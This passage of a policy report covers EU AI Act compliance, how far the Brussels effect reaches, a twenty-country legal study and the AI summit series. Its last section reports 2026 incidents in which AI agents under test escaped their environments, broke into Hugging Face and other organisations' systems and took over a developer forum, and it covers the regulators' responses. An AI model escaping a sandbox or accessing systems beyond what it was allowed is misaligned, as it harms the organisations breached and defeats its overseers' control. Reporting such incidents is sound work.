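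The Act contains checks on self-assessment. Signatories of the Code must use outside evaluators in most cases, and the Commission can fine a company for giving it a false answer. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for company staff to report breaches. But the channel works only if staff use it, and the AI Office would have trouble proving an answer false without testing the model. Article 92 allows such testing, so the critics are mainly asking the Commission to use its existing powers.

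Companies object to the burden. Meta complained that the Code goes further than the Act, which seems partly right, since the Code includes outside evaluation and Article 55 does not. But Meta was free not to sign, though it then had to find another way to comply. The heaviest duties apply to models that are very expensive to train, so the paperwork is a small part of a provider's costs. Smaller European companies have a better complaint, which is that they may not know whether a model they have modified counts as their own. Under the Commission's guidelines, it does if the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training, so most companies that adapt a frontier model for their own product do not take on its developer's duties.

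## Twenty middle powers: whether other countries follow the EU

The AI Act binds companies that sell into the EU, but EU rules often have effects well beyond it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, and argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU exports its standards without working through international institutions or seeking other countries' cooperation. If this happened with frontier AI, the Act could become the core of an international regime without a treaty. By December 2026 few governments had adopted anything like the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Companies may be applying some of those rules outside the EU, but this is harder to observe.

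### Two routes and five conditions

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written while the Act was still a proposal, distinguishes two ways EU rules can spread. On the de facto route, companies follow the rules outside the EU because one standard is cheaper than several. On the de jure route, other legislatures pass similar laws. The first can lead to the second, since a company that already meets the EU standard everywhere may want its domestic competitors to bear the same costs.

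Bradford's theory sets five conditions for the company route. Frontier AI meets some of them better than others.

The regulator first needs a large market. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and most leading American developers have signed at least part of the Code of Practice. But market size gives the EU little influence over a model that nobody sells there, such as Mythos 5.1.

The regulator also needs the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The Commission has the legal powers but too few staff. Its rules are stricter than almost anyone else's, but Slaughter and May (2026) found in September that many of the issues that matter most to model providers were still unclear. Companies can hardly adopt the rules worldwide until they know what they have to do to comply.

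The fourth condition is that the target of the rules cannot easily move away. Investors can shift their capital to another country, but consumers mostly stay where they are. The AI Act applies wherever a developer has its headquarters, so a developer could not avoid it by relocating and could only leave the European market or launch there later.

Last, the company must find it impractical or too expensive to treat markets differently. This condition, called non-divisibility, is the main point of dispute. Schwab and colleagues summarise Christoph's argument that AI differs from data protection in this respect. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the EU's privacy law, and then had no reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models,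 where reducing risk may require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures all apply to the model and that customising a model for each market would cost too much, so the Code becomes a worldwide baseline for its signatories.

Both are partly right, because some of the Code's duties are easier to limit to the EU than others. Securing a model's weights protects the same files wherever the customers live, and one set of pre-release tests can serve every market. Developers can easily report to the AI Office without reporting to other governments. Safeguards are an intermediate case, since developers can evidently vary them by customer, as they already do when they give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards. People in Brazil or Japan might therefore benefit from the tests and security measures that EU rules require without their governments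 learning the results.

### How the study chose and coded countries

Schwab and colleagues read the laws of twenty jurisdictions to find out whether legislatures copy the EU. They call these jurisdictions AI middle powers because they host no frontier developer but matter as markets, as regional rule-makers or in international negotiations. The study sets the threshold for a frontier developer at 10^26 training operations and estimates that Mistral AI's and Cohere's models fall below it, so France and Canada count as middle powers.

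The sample consists of the EU, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The researchers wanted regional variety and languages they could mostly read. They also scored every member except the EU on economic weight, defence, resources and computing, diplomacy, democracy and AI institutions, and participation in international AI governance. Scores ranged from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, so the sample is varied but not necessarily representative.

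Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and government websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or addressed risks specific to such models. Provisions on losing control of AI, or on AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, qualified automatically. The researchers excluded defence and national security, and companies' voluntary commitments.

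They then sorted the provisions into four areas and recorded who had to do what and with what legal force. If a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded a "confirmed absence". Outside experts checked the findings for each country. The result was 101 documents with 382 relevant provisions, and 205 confirmed absences.

### Many provisions, few binding duties

| Area | Jurisdictions with any provision | Main weakness |
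|---|---|---|
| Assessment of systemic risk | 16 | Fewer than a quarter of provisions require the assessor to share the result with a named authority |
| Evaluation and verification | 16 | Only 6 of 136 provisions are binding |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | 18 | 56% of the 127 prohibitions don't specify any way of detecting a breach |
| Serious incident reporting | 10, not counting France and Germany, where EU law supplies the duty | Only 3 of 27 provisions set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

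Schwab and colleagues conclude that the jurisdictions' AI rules are becoming similar in form but differ in legal force. Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are binding. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own. The binding rules mostly apply to organizations that use or distribute AI, such as platforms, courts and public bodies, rather than to the companies that build models.

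The findings on definitions are the most relevant to the Brussels effect. Seventeen jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or something close to it, but only the EU and South Korea use a measurable property, training computation, to help decide which models to cover. Other governments have borrowed the Act's older idea of high-risk uses, such as hiring, but only South Korea has taken up its classification of models.

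CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* also found few imitators of the EU AI Act. Peru was the exception, with two AI laws that echo the EU's, but its oversight was weak. Schwab and colleagues found that Peru did not define general-purpose AI or place any duty on model developers, so even Peru had not copied the Act's rules for frontier models.

Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would go further in copying the EU by placing mandatory duties on providers, but none had passed by the end of July. Such bills can stall for lack of support, as in Chile. An expert described the Chilean government's revised text as closely modelled on the AI Act. Universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

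The study has limits that affect this reading. Its four areas and its thresholds come partly from the AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. It counts provisions, which measures how much a government has written rather than how strict its rules are. It also covers what the texts require rather than what officials and companies do. The team relied on AI-assisted translation for Korean, Arabic, German and Hebrew.

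The paper also contains inconsistencies. Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas according to the abstract, but fifteen according to the conclusion. A Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts is treated as binding in the main text but labelled soft law in the bibliography. Most relevantly, according to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty on developers to evaluate models, but the main text lists one in South Korea's law. None of this changes the broad finding that binding rules for developers are rare.

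### South Korea: a similar law with small penalties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Yoo (2026) describes it as the second comprehensive AI regime, after the EU's. The Act has rules for generative AI, for "high-impact" uses and for "high-performance" models.

South Korea's rules for high-impact uses of AI resemble the EU's high-risk rules. The law's list, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes energy, medical devices, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring, loans and the assessment of pupils. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators in these areas need a plan to protect users, a way for humans to intervene, and records of their safety measures.

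The high-performance category is closer to the EU's systemic-risk group. Operators may have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. But fewer models qualify. South Korea's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and be one that could have a broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the US International Trade Administration's guide *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

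The law does not require developers to report serious incidents. The nearest equivalent is voluntary guidance for financial companies. In the summer, the government was consulting on a notification for high-performance AI that might narrow the gap.

Park (2026) reports that fines under South Korea's law are capped at 30 million won, about $20,000, a tiny fraction of the EU's maximum. The government has also deferred most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that call the effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also notes that the government renamed the law's oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee.

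The law still gives the ministry some hold over foreign companies. Those above certain sizes must appoint a local representative, as they must in the EU. The threshold is 1 trillion won ($662 million) in total revenue, 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in revenue from AI services, or a million average daily users in the country.

South Korea seems to have learned from Brussels, but its threshold of 10^26 matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, not the EU's. This mixture fits the interpretation in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) that the Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance, in which jurisdictions try different rules for a shared problem and learn from one another's results.

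### Japan: guidance that companies may treat as orders

Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in 2025. It commits the government to a national AI plan. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the act contains no fines. Schwab and colleagues record 25 Japanese provisions on general-purpose AI, none of them in hard law.

The strictest requirements are in a 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI. Suppliers must complete check sheets and pass verification before release, and officials check the system again after a major model update. Public bodies must also report incidents to another part of the government.

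A supplier that ignored the guideline would not break the law but might lose the contract. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of screening telecommunications suppliers, where guidance achieved its aim without naming the company it targeted. The researchers' coding would have missed this because they recorded legal form.

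This is a reason not to equate soft law with weak governance, but the evidence comes from one anonymous interview. What works on a domestic telecommunications company may not work on an American developer that gets only a small part of its revenue from Japanese government contracts. The guideline also covers only what the state buys, while the EU's rules apply whether or not the customer is a government.

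### The United Kingdom: a large institute and no law for developers

Britain has 44 provisions on general-purpose AI, more than any jurisdiction in the sample except the EU and Australia. Twelve are binding, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which deal with harmful content and crime. None of the twelve imposes a duty on a model's developer.

Instead, the state itself does much of the risk assessment. Britain has a third of all the provisions in the study that make a public authority responsible for assessing systemic risk. UK AISI's approach to evaluation and the EU's Code are the only two documents in the sample that call for tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do. British testers and EU regulators thus look for much the same dangers, but UK AISI has no legal powers.

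Eleven jurisdictions in the study have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues think governments could close this gap by attaching consequences to evaluations they already carry out, without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to ban. Britain would be an obvious candidate.

### California and New York: similar duties without coordination

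The rules most similar to the EU Code are in American states, which the study excluded. On 29 September 2025, California enacted Senate Bill 53, the first state law aimed at developers of frontier models. The Commission had published the Code less than three months earlier.

| Subject | EU Code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories with systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue |
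| Safety framework | Write one and give it to the AI Office | Publish one |
| Outside evaluators | Required in most cases | The developer discloses whether it used them |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act | $1 million per violation |

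SB 53 and EU law both require a company to write down how it manages severe risks and to report when something goes wrong, but they differ on what counts as going wrong. Schwab and colleagues cite research that found no direct counterpart in EU law to SB 53's "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incidents". A developer with one monitoring team may therefore have to classify the same event twice.

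The resemblance most likely comes from a shared source, the safety frameworks that the leading developers had already written and had promised in Seoul to publish. No treaty or joint committee produced it. California's requirement to publish is closer to the Seoul text than to the Code, which requires developers to send the full framework to a regulator.

New York's borrowing is easier to trace, because Governor Kathy Hochul said that the RAISE Act, which she signed in December 2025, built on California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A company that operates in the EU, California and New York will have good reason to build one reporting system around the shortest deadlines. For some incidents American law sets the shortest deadline, so the pressure towards a common standard does not come only from the EU.

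An attempt to block the state laws also failed in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip President Trump's budget bill of a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI rules, according to CEPA's *The Washington Effect*.

### Pressure from Washington and delay in Brussels

The same article asks whether influence now runs the other way, with American deregulation leading the EU to loosen its own rules. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and King & Spalding called the need for such an extension a "structural deficiency". But the EU had domestic reasons for the delay and left its rules for general-purpose models unchanged, so American influence explains at most part of the delay.

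In August 2025 Trump threatened substantial extra tariffs on countries with digital taxes, laws or regulations that he considered discriminatory. Scott (2025) reported in *Trump Squares Off with Brussels Over its Digital Rulebook* that the administration was also considering visa restrictions on EU officials who enforced such rules. The Commission replied that regulating its own market was a sovereign right and that its digital rules had never been part of the trade talks.

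In July 2026, a day after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google, Trump said he was opening an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. He promised that the penalties on American companies would be "entirely reversed", according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*.

On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 15% on goods from the EU, Japan and South Korea, among others. If Washington judged consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory, the rate could rise to 20% for the EU and Japan and 25% for South Korea, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*. The stated reason was excess manufacturing capacity, and it would be wrong to count these tariffs as punishment for digital rules. No dispute so far has concerned a fine under the AI Act, because the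 Commission has not imposed one on a model provider.

The threats may matter more to governments that are still deciding whether to legislate. A country with a smaller market than the EU's has less to bargain with and can avoid the risk by doing nothing. Policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that the EU could regulate foreign technology companies in the past partly because few people paid attention, which is no longer true. He advises middle powers to govern how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. Schwab and colleagues reply that most middle powers already do.

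### Whether the window is closing

Christoph argued in an April 2026 article that the window for a Brussels effect is closing. Companies cannot wait for the EU to finish its guidance, so they build separate compliance systems for each jurisdiction based on their own interpretation of the rules. Merging those systems later is expensive. On this view, EU requirements could still shape how companies build frontier models, but only if the EU specifies them early enough.

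Some later developments weaken the argument. The Commission started using its powers over general-purpose models in August, as planned. American companies already cooperate with EU enforcement on data portability and interoperability, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* points out, despite their government's objections to EU digital rules. The Code is also already written in detail, so its signatories have to guess less about incident deadlines and safety frameworks than providers of high-risk systems do about their duties.

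But Christoph's argument depends only on companies keeping their European compliance separate, and nobody outside the companies has good evidence on whether they do. A useful test would be whether a developer that changes its safeguards at the AI Office's request makes the same change for customers outside the EU. The Commission had not publicly ordered such a change by December.

Countries can also benefit from EU law without copying it. Switzerland has only one document in the study, which expert reviewers attributed to its reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU. Iradukunda suggests a more active approach, in which a government collects its own reports of serious incidents, sorts them by the Code's categories and shares them with the AI Office. Kenya, for example, has promised an incident-reporting channel but not yet set one up. Sharing reports in this way would connect Kenya to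 a regulator with the power to act on them. However, the AI Office would decide what to do with the reports, and it could restrict a model only on the EU market.

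## Paris, New Delhi and Geneva: how the summits changed purpose

Of the twenty middle powers that Schwab and colleagues studied, all but Nigeria, South Africa and Taiwan endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 New Delhi summit. Most of these seventeen have few or no binding rules for model developers, but endorsing a declaration is much easier for a government than passing a law. With so little required of participants, the summits have grown quickly, while their focus has moved from the severe risks of frontier models to investment, access and adoption.

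| Summit | Main subject | Signatories of the main text | Promises by companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks of frontier models | 28 countries and the EU | Nothing specific |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Frontier risks and testing | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers from 27 nations agreed a second text | Safety frameworks with thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation, trust, governance | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None in the main text |
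| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, development and adoption | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Data on how people use AI; tests in more languages |

### Paris: safety as part of one theme in five

France held the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host, and called it the AI Action Summit. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 people came and describes President Emmanuel Macron's vision for the meeting as optimistic and forward-looking. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists its five themes as public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. By choosing these themes, France had moved the agenda away from frontier risk before any American official spoke.

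The joint statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) lists a few concrete results. Its founding members launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

The Paris statement devotes one short paragraph to safety. The signatories "commend" the role of the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promise to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information, but they do not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, the risks that most worried the governments at Bletchley Park.

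The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and several had not. The signatories of the Paris statement neither named the late companies nor asked anyone to compare the published frameworks, so the main deadline in the series passed without any official judgement on whether the companies had met it.

Published counts of the Paris signatories vary. The list on the Canadian government's site has 60 entries: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 61 for Paris, and the Law Gazette counted 60 governments plus the two organisations. The counts may differ because some countries signed late. The United States and Britain did not sign.

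### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The American government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. The closest it came to an explanation was Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he complained about two EU laws, the Digital Services Act on online content and the GDPR on personal data. He said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. In the version the Spectator published, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, he said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

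The speech was less hostile to international rules than these lines suggest. Vance said the world needed regulatory regimes that foster AI rather than strangle it. He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would protect the public or the company (*Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, lmmx, 2025). This is a fair question about licensing schemes that small competitors could not afford, but a weak objection to the Seoul commitments, which bind only the companies that sign them. Near the end he added that some safety concerns still matter, but that governments should focus on the opportunity.

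None of this shows which sentence in the statement Washington could not accept. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) mentions reports that the Americans disliked the wording, which was said to include references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel at the UN. The US administration was suspicious of international bodies and would probably have opposed this commitment.

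A spokesman for the British prime minister said Britain had not signed the declaration because it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. He denied that Britain was following the United States. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords five months later, Twycross (2025), a junior minister, repeated both reasons and added that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. She also restated the government's ambition to legislate on AI.

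The two governments seem to have objected for opposite reasons. The US thought the summits focused too much on safety, while the UK thought the text was too vague about security. The UK's position fits its institute's change of name that month, but some observers weren't convinced by it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The fact-checking charity Full Fact published a statement titled *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (Full Fact, 2025).

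A year later, Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains less on global governance than the Paris statement and no more on national security. If vagueness had been the main problem in Paris, Britain should have found the New Delhi declaration harder to sign. Britain and the United States have now made the same choice at two summits in a row. This doesn't prove that Britain follows the United States, but it makes the denial less persuasive.

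### New Delhi: a declaration that requires nothing

India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. It was the first in the series to be held in the Global South. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that heads of state and the chief executives of large technology companies attended the five-day event, and that a "$200 billion boost" accompanied the declaration.

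The number of endorsers grew after the summit closed. India counted 88 countries and organisations on 21 February. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91. The full text of the declaration on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade (AI Impact Summit, 2026) lists 89 endorsers, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Two of those listed are organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, so the 91 endorsers include 89 countries.

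The countries that endorsed the declaration are a mixed group that includes the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Iran, and Cuba. Thirty-six countries on the embassy's list had not signed in Paris, but seven that did are missing: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. The African Union Commission is missing too, so a summit intended to represent developing countries lost two of Africa's largest economies and the continent's main political body as signatories.

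The declaration commits its endorsers to very little. Under each of its seven subjects, they acknowledge an existing project or document.

| Subject | Project or document | How the endorsers treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "Take note"; voluntary and non-binding |
| Economic growth | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses | "Take note"; voluntary |
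| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices | "Recognize"; voluntary and non-binding |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "Take note"; voluntary |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | "Take note"; voluntary |
| Skills | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development | "Take note"; principles voluntary |
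| Energy and infrastructure | Principles on efficient AI and a guide to resilient infrastructure | "Recognize" the principles, "take note" of the guide; principles voluntary |

A government could endorse all seven rows and then do nothing without breaking its word. The text is probably the least demanding in the series, since even the Bletchley Declaration, which is mostly description, contains a promise to meet again.

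The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Its paragraph on secure and trusted AI refers to the technology's "potential security aspects" and recommends voluntary, industry-led measures, along with policies that enable innovation. The declaration does not mention frontier models, the Seoul commitments, the institutes' Network or the International AI Safety Report.

"Inclusive" and "sustainable", the words that had reportedly bothered Washington, are also gone. So is the UN dialogue, and the endorsers promise to respect "national sovereignty". These changes probably explain the American signature. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and head of the US delegation, said in his *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that Vance had sought in Paris to shift the conversation "from safety to opportunity". SpaceDaily's *US 'totally'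 rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying, before the leaders' text came out, that "we totally reject global governance of AI". He saw no contradiction in signing, and there is little, because the declaration governs nothing. But he also called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a necessity, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), and said the administration was working with Congress on a national one.

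Companies signed a separate text in New Delhi, the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, they promised to publish insights from anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and productivity, and to strengthen evaluations in more languages and local contexts. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI among the signatories.

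The second promise is the only safety item that survived. It addresses a weakness that the Network's language test had already exposed. But it covers only how widely companies test, while the Seoul commitments also covered what a company would do if the results were bad. A developer that found dangerous behaviour in twenty languages could still release the model without breaking the New Delhi promise.

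### Fewer promises from more countries

The summit texts readily support the argument that the series lost its purpose. In 2023 governments warned of catastrophic harm, and in 2024 companies promised not to deploy a model that was too dangerous. In 2026, 89 countries agreed a declaration on AI that did not use the word "risk". Official attention to severe risks fell over this period, even though models had become much more capable and there was more reason for concern. DGA Group observes that safety was a core theme at Bletchley Park but not in New Delhi.

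Others see the change as an improvement. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, were disappointed by the Paris result but welcomed the shift away from a focus on "AI safety". DGA Group says the New Delhi commitments treat lost jobs, language and equal access as important concerns for the Global South. A government whose citizens mostly lack access to the technology has little reason to focus on the risks of models it can neither build nor afford. It may need to benefit from the process before it accepts rules on those risks.

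There is also a practical argument for including many countries. Anyone can run a model with open weights in any country, and a company can build a data centre wherever power is cheap and the government is willing. A rule that only a few rich states accept would therefore be easy to avoid. On this view, the New Delhi summit brought together the countries that a global rule would need, and they can settle its content later.

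This argument is right about what a worldwide rule would eventually need, but it overstates what New Delhi added. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier models, had already signed the Bletchley Park declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. The United States, under a new government, did not sign in Paris, but a year later it signed the New Delhi text, which no longer covered the difficult subjects. The signatures therefore show that 89 countries will endorse a declaration that imposes no obligations on them, which is weak evidence about whether they would accept any. A single sentence on severe risks would have been a better test, because refusals would have shown where countries disagree.

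A future host could cover both aims by combining a broad meeting with a smaller one, as Bletchley Park and Seoul did. Access and development would be on the main programme, with a separate working group on severe risks. New Delhi's declaration does not mention such a group. Meanwhile, the institutes kept comparing methods through the Network without relying on the summits, but promises about what to do with the results have had no other forum.

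### A new host every time and no secretariat

The summit series has never had a secretariat, a permanent office that would keep its records, prepare its meetings and remind members of what they agreed. Each host starts with its own staff, budget and reasons for wanting the summit. The name has also changed each time, from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Seoul Summit, then the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit.

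The harm is clearest in the commitments that later summit texts leave out. In May 2024, ministers in Seoul agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions them, and no official was responsible for finding out what had happened. Work outside safety has disappeared too. The New Delhi text does not mention France's platform for public-interest AI, although India co-hosted the Paris summit, and a new set of principles on retraining has replaced the observatories on jobs. In Paris, the signatories listed the events at which they would follow up their commitments, including a summit in Kigali and a conference in Thailand, but did not include the next summit in their own series.

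A subject returns to the summit agenda only if someone wants it there. Britain wanted to discuss frontier risk because it had just built a team to test models, and India wanted to discuss development. Countries that volunteer to host usually hope to attract investment and present themselves well, and a public list of broken promises would not help with either.

The International AI Safety Report also came out of the first summit, but it has its own chair and secretariat, and it appeared on schedule before the Paris and New Delhi summits. It could continue while hosts changed their minds because its staff did not work for them. It also has a much easier job, since it makes no recommendations.

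Rotating the host has advantages that a permanent office might weaken. Each host has a reason to make its own summit succeed, and India brought in countries that Britain probably would not have reached. A secretariat would also need money and members' approval. The United States might well refuse to join anything that looked like an organisation, since Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that AI must not be subject to "bureaucracies and centralised control". A small office that only published each government's promises and whether it had kept them would be harder to describe as central control, but governments that did not want their promises tracked could still object.

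### Geneva, 21 and 22 June 2027

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit in Geneva under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". It is mainly inviting the ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of state and government, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. Ministers can spend longer on a technical text than presidents can, and ministers agreed in Seoul to work on shared thresholds. But a minister for communications or research cannot commit a defence ministry, and is less likely to get a company's chief executive to attend.

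Blick (2026), a Swiss newspaper, put the budget for the 2027 Geneva summit at six million francs, which it called rather modest compared with earlier summits. Switzerland aims for a joint declaration that governments would develop further at the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates. No earlier host had planned its text around the next meeting, and if the Emirates cooperate, this plan would do a little of what a secretariat does.

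Albert Rösti, the federal councillor in charge, wants as little regulation as possible. He told an industry meeting in Bern that companies should set their own guidelines and standards for trustworthy AI, beyond the Council of Europe's human rights convention, which Switzerland has signed. He welcomed the recent decisions by large American developers to slow down, and argued that a company whose product does serious harm also ruins its own reputation. Reputation restrains companies most when outsiders can see what went wrong. In February 2026, it didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

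Members of all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, the lower house of parliament, thought the government was aiming too low. They jointly filed a motion for more resources and an explicit goal of working towards verifiable results. Gerhard Andrey, a Green who backed the motion, said handling extreme risks was especially urgent. Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party pointed to automated cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Parties from the Greens to the right-wing Swiss People's Party, Rösti's own, rarely support the same demand about AI.

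The government has since moved towards them. In a column for Inside IT, a Swiss technology site, Andrey wrote that after initial hesitation the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, recommended accepting the motion and had become more ambitious in public. Andrey is not a neutral source, and recommending a motion is easy. Rösti may also still prefer minimal regulation, since a government can promise verifiable results without regulating anyone. For instance, it could ask each country that hosts a frontier developer to publish, by a fixed date, a list of that developer's models that outside testers had examined before release, and anyone could check whether the list had appeared.

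Andrey goes further and proposes an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, as already exists for nuclear energy, large banks and dangerous chemicals. He also proposes independent tests to replace the developers' own. The Swiss test institute for cybersecurity would examine AI models much as the Spiez Laboratory examines chemical and biological agents. The institute would depend on the consent of foreign companies, as UK AISI does.

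His other model is Basel, where central banks and supervisors have negotiated rules for large banks for more than fifty years. The Basel committee cannot make law either, and its members apply its standards through their own national rules. But it keeps the same members from one meeting to the next and has a permanent secretariat to prepare their work, whereas the Swiss government has so far budgeted for a two-day summit.

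## AI agents' unauthorised access in 2026: who responded, and with what powers

No summit was due between New Delhi in February 2026 and Geneva in June 2027, so the response to the incidents of summer 2026 came from the institutes, the European Commission and several bodies outside the three parts this report covers. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. According to METR, about 700 agents took part.

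There were other cases before and after. In May, OpenAI agents misused RubyGems, where programmers share software. Between 11 May and 2 July, about 3,100 agents turned DseWiki, a German site for developers, into their own message board, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into three organisations' systems during security tests. In September, Google admitted that a Gemini model had done the same to three companies, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* lists similar cases at Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot.

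Most of these agents were in testing or training, the stage at which EU law is least clear and the institutes depend most on the developers' consent.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Basis | What the body could demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose their cases | The companies' own choice; EU law requires reports to the AI Office, not to the public | Not applicable |
| Early August and 28 September | UK AISI reports its own tests | Agreements with developers | Nothing without consent |
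| Late August | The Commission sends its first information requests | Article 91 of the AI Act | Documents and answers, with possible fines |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research publish investigations | OpenAI's invitation | Nothing without consent |
| September | State attorneys general investigate | State law | Usually documents, by subpoena |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary promise | Nothing |
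| 30 September | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission probe | Consumer-protection law | Documents and testimony |
| October and November | The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | Article 91 of the AI Act | Documents and answers, with possible fines |

### Disclosure and investigation by consent

No American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like these, according to Fortune (2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told the magazine that existing US transparency laws would not cover them. California's SB 53, for example, counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

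OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their cases before these became public, officials said on 31 July (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, The Indian Express). Outsiders could not see this contact. On 30 July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, had complained of "silence" from Europe (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

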